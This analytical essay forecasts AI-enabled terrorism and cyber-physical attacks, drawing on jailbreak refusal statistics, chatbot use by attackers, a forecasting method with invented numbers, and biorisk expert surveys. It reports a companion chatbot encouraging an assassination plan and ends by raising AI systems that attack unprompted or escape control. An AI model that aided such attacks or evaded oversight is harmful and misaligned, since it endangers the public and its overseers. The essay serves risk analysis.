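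Public AI models refuse many requests for help with hacking, which is an obstacle for attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests that used tricks to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, ten tries would give an attacker a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. But an attack needs many answers, and OpenAI monitors accounts it considers risky and applies stricter limits to them.

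Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can watch or limit its use in this way. That makes the 36 percent in the Frenos study more worrying than it looks next to the leading models' 90 percent, because open-weight models tend to catch up with them after some months.

### What violent attackers have asked chatbots

People who commit violence have started to use AI, but in the best-known cases they wanted help with ordinary weapons. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the fireworks and fuel inside it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks.

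Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device. OpenAI said the model had given only information that was already public and had warned against illegal acts. An experienced soldier would also have known a good deal about explosives without a chatbot.

The second case was intended to be deadlier. On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism, and US prosecutors said records from an AI chat program showed that Bartkus had researched how to make powerful explosions. But Bartkus also had human help. Prosecutors charged Daniel Park, from Washington State, with supplying chemicals for the bomb, and Park died in custody before trial.

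Nobody can say how much the chatbots helped in either case, because that would require knowing what the two attackers would have found with a search engine. Both used weapons that terrorists had used long before AI.

Later cases follow the same pattern, though they were not clearly terrorism. Finnish investigators said a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala in May 2025 had used ChatGPT while preparing. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account the previous June over violent content but decided then not to tell the police.

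Investigators will find chatbot conversations on attackers' phones more often because so many people use chatbots. Finding one doesn't prove that the chatbot helped with the attack, any more than finding a search history proves that the searches did.

AI might also affect motive. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth in revenge for a colonial massacre in India. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which responded approvingly to his plan. He was also mentally ill, and a court could not easily separate the chatbot's effect from that of his illness. The case is some evidence that a chatbot can encourage a person who already has violent ideas, but it does not suggest that AI makes people interested in attacking industrial equipment such as pumps.

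No terrorist is publicly known to have used AI to sabotage machinery through a computer. The hackers in the August warning are unidentified, so they could in theory be an exception. But Sabin's experts discussed AI mainly as a help to hackers backed by states. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said such hackers like infrastructure because even a small disruption is highly visible. That visibility would appeal to terrorists too.

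### Who gains the most

AI has not made cars, knives or fire any harder to use, so the last barrier, the availability of simpler methods, remains. Forescout's researchers thought that even hackers would, for now, find the kind of attack they had tested less attractive than easier ways into industrial systems, because of its difficulty and cost. If people who already hack machinery prefer the simplest method, a terrorist who has never done it has even more reason to.

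AI weakens one explanation for the lack of attacks, which is that conspirators cannot trust a hacker they meet online because he might be an informer. They can ask a model instead, though the company that runs it may read the conversation and call the police. That risk disappears with an open-weight model they run themselves. Jacobsen expected a future cyberterrorist to be a loner, and with AI such a person no longer has to master every stage of an attack.

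AI should help attackers most when hacking is the only skill they lack. An Islamic State supporter who defaces websites can already break in, but would still not know the plant. An engineer or a water company's former employee knows the plant but usually can't hack. Vitek Boden was such an insider at Maroochy, and engineers are common among jihadists. In a simulation, a model can now supply the skill these people lack for about $50.

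## How to forecast misuse of AI

If a model can do for $50 in a simulation what once took a skilled hacker, forecasts of terrorist attacks on machinery should rise. The size of the increase is harder to judge, because an attack takes more than hacking skill. Someone must also want to frighten people, choose hacking over a car or a rifle, and make the machinery cause harm. A forecaster who estimates each of these separately can see which ones AI has changed, and critics can point to the estimate they dispute.

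### Eight steps

1. Write a scoreable event that names the attacker, the threshold of harm and the deadline, and add a rule for disputed cases.
2. Choose a base rate. If the event has never happened, estimate a rate from the quiet years and say which years you counted.
3. Split the risk into the number of willing actors, the share of them who try this method in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the size of the effect. The first three multiplied together should roughly match the base rate.
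4. Adjust each number for the evidence about AI. Leave a number alone if the evidence doesn't bear on it.
5. Check the simpler alternatives. AI may help a bomber as much as a hacker, in which case the share who try hacking has no reason to rise.
6. State a range and a best estimate.
7. List the signs that would move the estimate, before any of them appears.
8. Score the forecast on the deadline, and publish the score.

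The threshold in the first step determines how soon anyone can learn from the forecast. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, defined a catastrophic misuse as one causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage through weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against infrastructure, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). California's law on advanced AI sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

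Thresholds this high make sense for a company deciding whether to release a model. But no terrorist hack has come close to them, so a forecaster who used only these thresholds might never find out whether the method works. It is better to forecast a smaller event as well.

### An example with invented numbers

The event to forecast is an attack during 2027 that passes the four tests of actor, aim, means and effect, and either hurts somebody or does at least $1 million of physical damage. If governments and researchers still disagree about the attacker a year later, the case counts as unresolved.

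Suppose that 200 groups worldwide would be willing to carry out a cyber-physical terror attack, that 2 percent of them try in a given year, and that 0.5 percent of attempts succeed. None of these numbers comes from data. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years. Fifteen years without a successful attack are compatible with rates up to ten times as high.

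Now suppose AI raises the chance of success to 3 percent. In a second scenario, the better odds also persuade more groups to try. The last column of the table gives the probability of at least one attack in a year, 1 − e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of attacks a year.

| Invented case | Willing groups | Share who try | Chance of success | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one |
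|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 200 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.02 | 2% |
| AI raises success | 200 | 2% | 3% | 0.12 | 11% |
| AI also raises the share who try | 200 | 6% | 3% | 0.36 | 30% |

Most of the increase comes from the success rate, which rises sixfold, while the share of people who try triples. Measured in logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, the success rate accounts for 62 percent of the increase and the share who try for 38 percent.

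The share of violent groups that try to hack a plant is the least measured part of the forecast. Researchers can test how often a model gets through a simulated network, and police and academics keep rough counts of violent groups, but nobody has counted how many groups have considered such an attack and gone ahead.

One way to check the invented 2 percent rate is to compare it with the public record. If 2 percent of 200 groups try an attack each year, there are four attempts a year and 60 in 15 years, nearly all of them failures. The public knows of no such attempt that clearly came from a terrorist group. Even if only one failure in twenty came to light, the chance of hearing about none of the 60 would be less than 5 percent. So the rate is probably too high, unless most attempts end before anybody notices them.

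AI's effect on the forecast depends on the success rate without AI, which nobody knows. If 0.2 percent try and 5 percent of them succeed, the expected number without AI is still 0.02 a year. If AI multiplies the success rate by six, the expected number again rises to 0.12. But if AI adds 2.5 percentage points, as it did in the table, the success rate rises from 5 to 7.5 percent and the expected number rises only to 0.03. The same evidence about AI can therefore mean a sixfold increase or a 50 percent increase, and multiplying is riskiest when the starting rate is tiny.

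The fifth step is a reason to doubt the bottom row. Two thirds of the terrorist car rammings in Western countries since 2014 killed somebody, so a group that chooses by results would not be much tempted by an improvement from 0.5 to 3 percent. It might still be tempted by curiosity, publicity or distance from the target, so the bottom row deserves a little weight.

If we give the top row a weight of 50 percent, the middle row 35 percent and the bottom row 15 percent, the weighted average is a 9 percent chance of at least one attack in 2027, with a range of 2 to 30 percent.

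Warning signs to list in advance would include the arrest of a suspect with plans of an industrial plant, a failed intrusion into a plant's control system, hacking instructions in a terrorist group's magazine, and a freely downloadable model that can attack a defended industrial network. All of these should appear before a successful attack, so they are also worth forecasting.

If no attack occurs in 2027, the 9 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.009, which looks excellent. A 2 percent forecast would score even better, and the 30 percent forecast would still get a respectable 0.09. One year without an attack is weak evidence about which forecast was right. Reweighting the three rows by how well each predicted such a year lowers the next forecast only from 9 to 8 percent. A single attack would raise it to 19 percent. Ten years in a row without an attack would nearly rule out the bottom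 row, which gives that outcome a chance of less than 3 percent.

### How the published models do it

The closest published work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), from the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI. It presents nine models of cyber attack. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The models break the chance of success down into steps such as getting in, moving through the network and doing harm.

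To estimate what AI adds to the risk, researchers asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that a model can solve a particular test problem, then estimate how many attackers there would be and how often they would succeed. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess and a range, discussed the differences with the others, and then answered again.

This took so long that the nine experts covered only one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different experts.

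AI available in late 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine models. No single factor explained the increase in all seven, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The estimates fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware against large companies. These decreases may be an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline and so cut off its long upper tail.

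In the one model that humans and Claude both estimated, their estimates of the chances of success differed by 6 percent on average. Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. In the invented example, too, the number of people trying was the weakest input.

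Two of the nine models cover infrastructure sabotage, one for small facilities and one for large. In both, the attackers are at the second-highest of five skill levels. Murray and colleagues did not model amateurs attacking infrastructure, the scenario that most resembles the old warnings, because they considered it unrealistic.

Misuse is hard to forecast when it has never happened. If amateurs have never attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift from AI gives zero. A forecaster has to start from a small positive number, so the second step estimates a rate from the years without attacks.

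The paper advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers get past all the safeguards on AI models. It counts damage only in dollars, which is a poor measure of attacks meant to cause fear. Its description of current AI dates from October 2025.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the six steps behind these models. They resemble steps one to six here, but SaferAI links each factor to a particular test score, which is more disciplined than adjusting by judgement. However, its method has no step for checking whether the attacker would prefer another weapon.

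Ignoring attackers' alternatives matters little when forecasting ransomware, because gangs have few better ways to earn the same money. For terrorism, it could make the forecast several times too high.

Jackson and colleagues compared this approach with the Bayesian network, a diagram of linked conditions in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. A network can include defenders' measures alongside the attacker's steps, but it cannot easily represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time. The number of probabilities to estimate can also grow exponentially as conditions are added.

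They also brought together 22 experts to discuss what stops either approach from working well. One difficulty is that the factors in a forecast are correlated. A model that helps write malware probably also helps hide it, so treating each step as independent is usually wrong. Adding detail can therefore make a forecast worse, because five factors have ten pairs that might be related and ten factors have 45.

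As AI spreads into ordinary hacking, forecasters will also struggle to tell how much it adds to attacks, because attacks made without it will become hard to find for comparison.

The most serious problem is validation, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while biosecurity experts mostly cannot. Terrorist hacking of machinery is a cyber risk, but it is closer to biology in this respect because those decades of data contain no clear case of it.

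Researchers are also testing language models as substitutes for expert panels, as in *Scalable Delphi* (2026). This could make forecasts far cheaper to update. But using models to estimate the danger of models is circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and policymakers may not trust a panel of models even when it performs well.

The models are useful despite these problems. Two forecasters may disagree by a factor of ten about expected damage and still agree that disconnecting exposed controllers from the internet would prevent more damage than a new rule for chatbots. That agreement is more useful to a water utility than either damage estimate.

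### The 2018 report and its five years

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known early forecast of AI misuse. It covers AI that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its forecast period ended in February 2023.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) forecast that AI would make attacks cheaper, more precisely targeted and harder to trace. Its examples included automated phishing emails, fabricated videos of politicians, and terrorists using commercial drones or self-driving cars to deliver explosives or cause crashes.

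Some of the predicted misuse had happened by the deadline, on a small scale. In 2019 fraudsters reportedly used AI to imitate an executive's voice and obtained about $240,000 from a British energy company. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender, but few people believed it. Armed groups were killing people with drones, but the drones generally had human pilots. No terrorist is known to have used a self-driving car as a weapon.

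*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described what to expect over the next five years if defences did not improve. It gave no probabilities or thresholds, so nobody can score its forecasts. Its list of misuses has held up well, but its timing was somewhat early. ChatGPT was less than three months old when the five years ended in February 2023, and most recorded misuse of AI came afterwards. Its predictions about terrorists have come true least, as with the older cyber forecasts, which were right about fraud and state operations but not about terrorism.

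### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying it. Dozens of countries were due to hold elections that year, and many people expected deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) to deceive large numbers of voters.

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked the warning against all 78 cases in WIRED's collection of AI use in the 2024 elections. Half were not deceptive. For the deceptive ones, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI and found that it would have been cheap.

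AI did little to help people who wanted to mislead voters because they could already use simpler methods, such as mislabeling an old photograph or editing a video deceptively.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted beforehand that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse", so they had a position to defend, but others reached similar conclusions. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, written for the Munich Security Conference, judged AI disinformation rarer and less effective than widely expected. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* agreed that the worst predictions had failed, but objected that there was too little data to conclude that AI had made no difference. That objection seems right, because a collection of known cases misses whatever circulated in private messages, and nobody measured how many votes AI disinformation changed.

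Prevention could also explain part of the result. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, sixteen American states passed laws on AI in elections, many of them requiring labels on synthetic media. But these laws are unlikely to be the main reason, because if deception is easy without AI, they would not have stopped most of it.

Some forecasts could not be proven wrong. In Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024), Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital fakes, wrote that AI-generated misinformation would "definitely" affect the election, though nobody knew by how much. A single changed vote would make that true, and no study could show that no votes had changed.

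### Forecasts with fixed words for probability

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does better because the terms in its assessments correspond to numerical ranges. "Unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35 percent and "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent.

In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that attackers were unlikely to make advanced use of AI before 2025. The forecast held up, but by less than a year. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. If "unlikely" is taken to mean a probability of 30 percent, the forecast has a Brier score of 0.09.

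The same assessment forecast that AI would give unskilled hackers "no uplift" in moving through a network over the next two years. Nobody measured this for real hackers, but three months after the period ended, a model completed an entire simulated company break-in by itself, so the forecast was at best barely right.

In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated advanced attacks unlikely "to 2027". It also forecast that AI was highly likely to increase the threat to poorly secured operational technology. Attackers hit such technology at American water systems in July 2026, but there is no public evidence that they used AI, so the attacks may not support the forecast. Scoring a forecast about the effects of AI requires finding out whether the attackers used it.

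In its latest forecast, from November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on the country's critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*. Ransomware gangs already attack hospitals, and a growing number of criminals write code with AI. The forecast has a deadline and a probability, but it will be hard to prove wrong unless the centre says how much use of AI makes malware "AI-powered".

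### What the biologists and superforecasters expected

The most careful forecasts of AI misuse are about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change under thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular ability.

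| Situation | Median expert's chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strict safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' medians were similar. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists' test score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so in April 2025, within months of the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. This result was not yet published when the experts made their forecasts, which were about five years too late.

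Based on the experts' own answers, their median forecast should then have risen from 0.3 to about 1.5 percent. A later study is a reason to be cautious about that increase. The nonprofit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete basic laboratory work related to making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

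For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a wet lab study before they were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of participants would complete the three main tasks with the internet alone and 27 percent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 percent with the internet alone (about five people) and 5.2 percent with AI (about four).

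Virologists overestimated the most, with median forecasts of 30 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025. Still, the two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated what AI could do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner at a lab bench. An intelligent reader could easily make both mistakes by being surprised at a high benchmark score and then treating it as a measure of danger.

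After seeing the trial, 26 forecasters lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In a hypothetical repeat where 25 percent succeed with AI and 5 percent without it, the fivefold uplift raised their median only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

In the invented hacking example, by contrast, a sixfold rise in success meant six times as many attacks, because every attack in the example depended on the factor that AI improves. The biological question covered accidents as well as deliberate releases, and many people who could cause an outbreak need no help from a chatbot. If only a third of the baseline risk grows with novices' skill, a fivefold increase in that third raises the total from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. Hacking forecasts need the same correction for insiders and state-trained hackers,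 who already have most of the skill.

### When a small probability is enough to act

The strongest reason to act on an uncertain forecast is the scale of the possible harm. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the danger from individuals or groups of up to five people starting an epidemic. It uses a chain of six factors, from the number of people with some relevant education to the number of deaths if an attack starts an epidemic.

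If AI gave 10 percent more science graduates the skill to make a virus, and also helped them plan, the yearly probability of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise from about 0.15 to 1.0 percent. There would still be no such epidemic in about 99 years out of 100. But an epidemic could kill millions, so the increase would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

Eleven reviewers put the rise at 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, about 1,200 deaths a year would be expected. A government that waited for the first such epidemic before acting would learn whether the estimate was right only after people had died. The case for acting early is especially strong for models that anyone can download, since a company cannot take them back if the optimistic forecast turns out wrong.

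This is a good argument for precaution against engineered epidemics, but it applies poorly to hacked pumps. In the invented example's worst row, with 0.36 attacks a year, each attack would have to kill about 33,000 people to reach 12,000 expected deaths a year. Nothing in the incident record suggests an effect of that size. A hack that destroyed generators across a region might do enormous damage, as in Lloyd's blackout scenario, but the forecaster needs separate, much lower estimates of how many people could do it and how often they would succeed. Combining the success rate of a small attack with the damage of a huge one gives an alarming but meaningless result.

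Righetti's chain also depends heavily on judgement. It puts the share of capable people who would try in a year at a few hundredths to a few tenths of a person per million, which no survey can measure. Expert forecasts can also be too imprecise to be useful. In 2005, a panel put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in truck bombs in 2007, so the forecast was right or badly misleading depending on whether the experts had such attacks in mind.

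Precaution also has drawbacks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that alarm about AI and elections could lead to poor policy, distract from other harms and reduce trust in democracy. Similarly, a city that spends its budget on defending against AI-driven sabotage may have less for the fences and spare transformers that protect the grid against rifle attacks. Taking pump controllers off the open internet mostly avoids this problem, because it is cheap and worth doing even if no terrorist ever tries to attack them.

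### If the attacker is automated

The people behind every attack in the incident record got tired, made mistakes, feared arrest and could work on only a few targets at a time. An AI system might do much of their work without those limits. Jackson and colleagues note that the usual methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of five allied English-speaking countries warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026).

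The objection is right that the record is short. A model first completed the simulated company attack in April 2026. A forecaster who counts only the time since then has eight months without an attack. That record is compatible with a rate as high as 4.5 attacks a year, so it proves almost nothing.

The argument that AI makes past attacks a poor guide is less convincing about machinery and motives. A manual switch works the same way whether or not the attacker used AI, and a pump in one town still can't flood another. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. If so, the old record is still useful for estimating how many groups are willing to attack and, in part, how much damage they would do, but estimating their chance of success needs fresh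 evidence.

A forecast also needs a separate estimate of how many attempts each group makes. The invented example assumes one a year, but an automated attacker could try hundreds of sites. Suppose 12 groups each try 100 sites a year, and only one attempt in 10,000 hurts anybody. The expected number of attacks that hurt someone is then 0.12 a year, the same as in the middle row of the table, even though each attempt is 300 times less likely to succeed. This probably overstates the risk, because sites with the same equipment tend to resist or fail together. These assumptions also imply more than a thousand failed attempts a year, some of which utilities would notice.

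An AI system might also attack machinery when no human wanted it to. This possibility needs a separate forecast, with its own event definition and base rate, because it doesn't depend on how many groups are willing to attack and doesn't fit the definition of terrorism. Jackson and colleagues note that even lists of cyber attack scenarios are incomplete, and that a full list is harder still to draw up for AI systems that escape human control, because there are no historical cases to go by.
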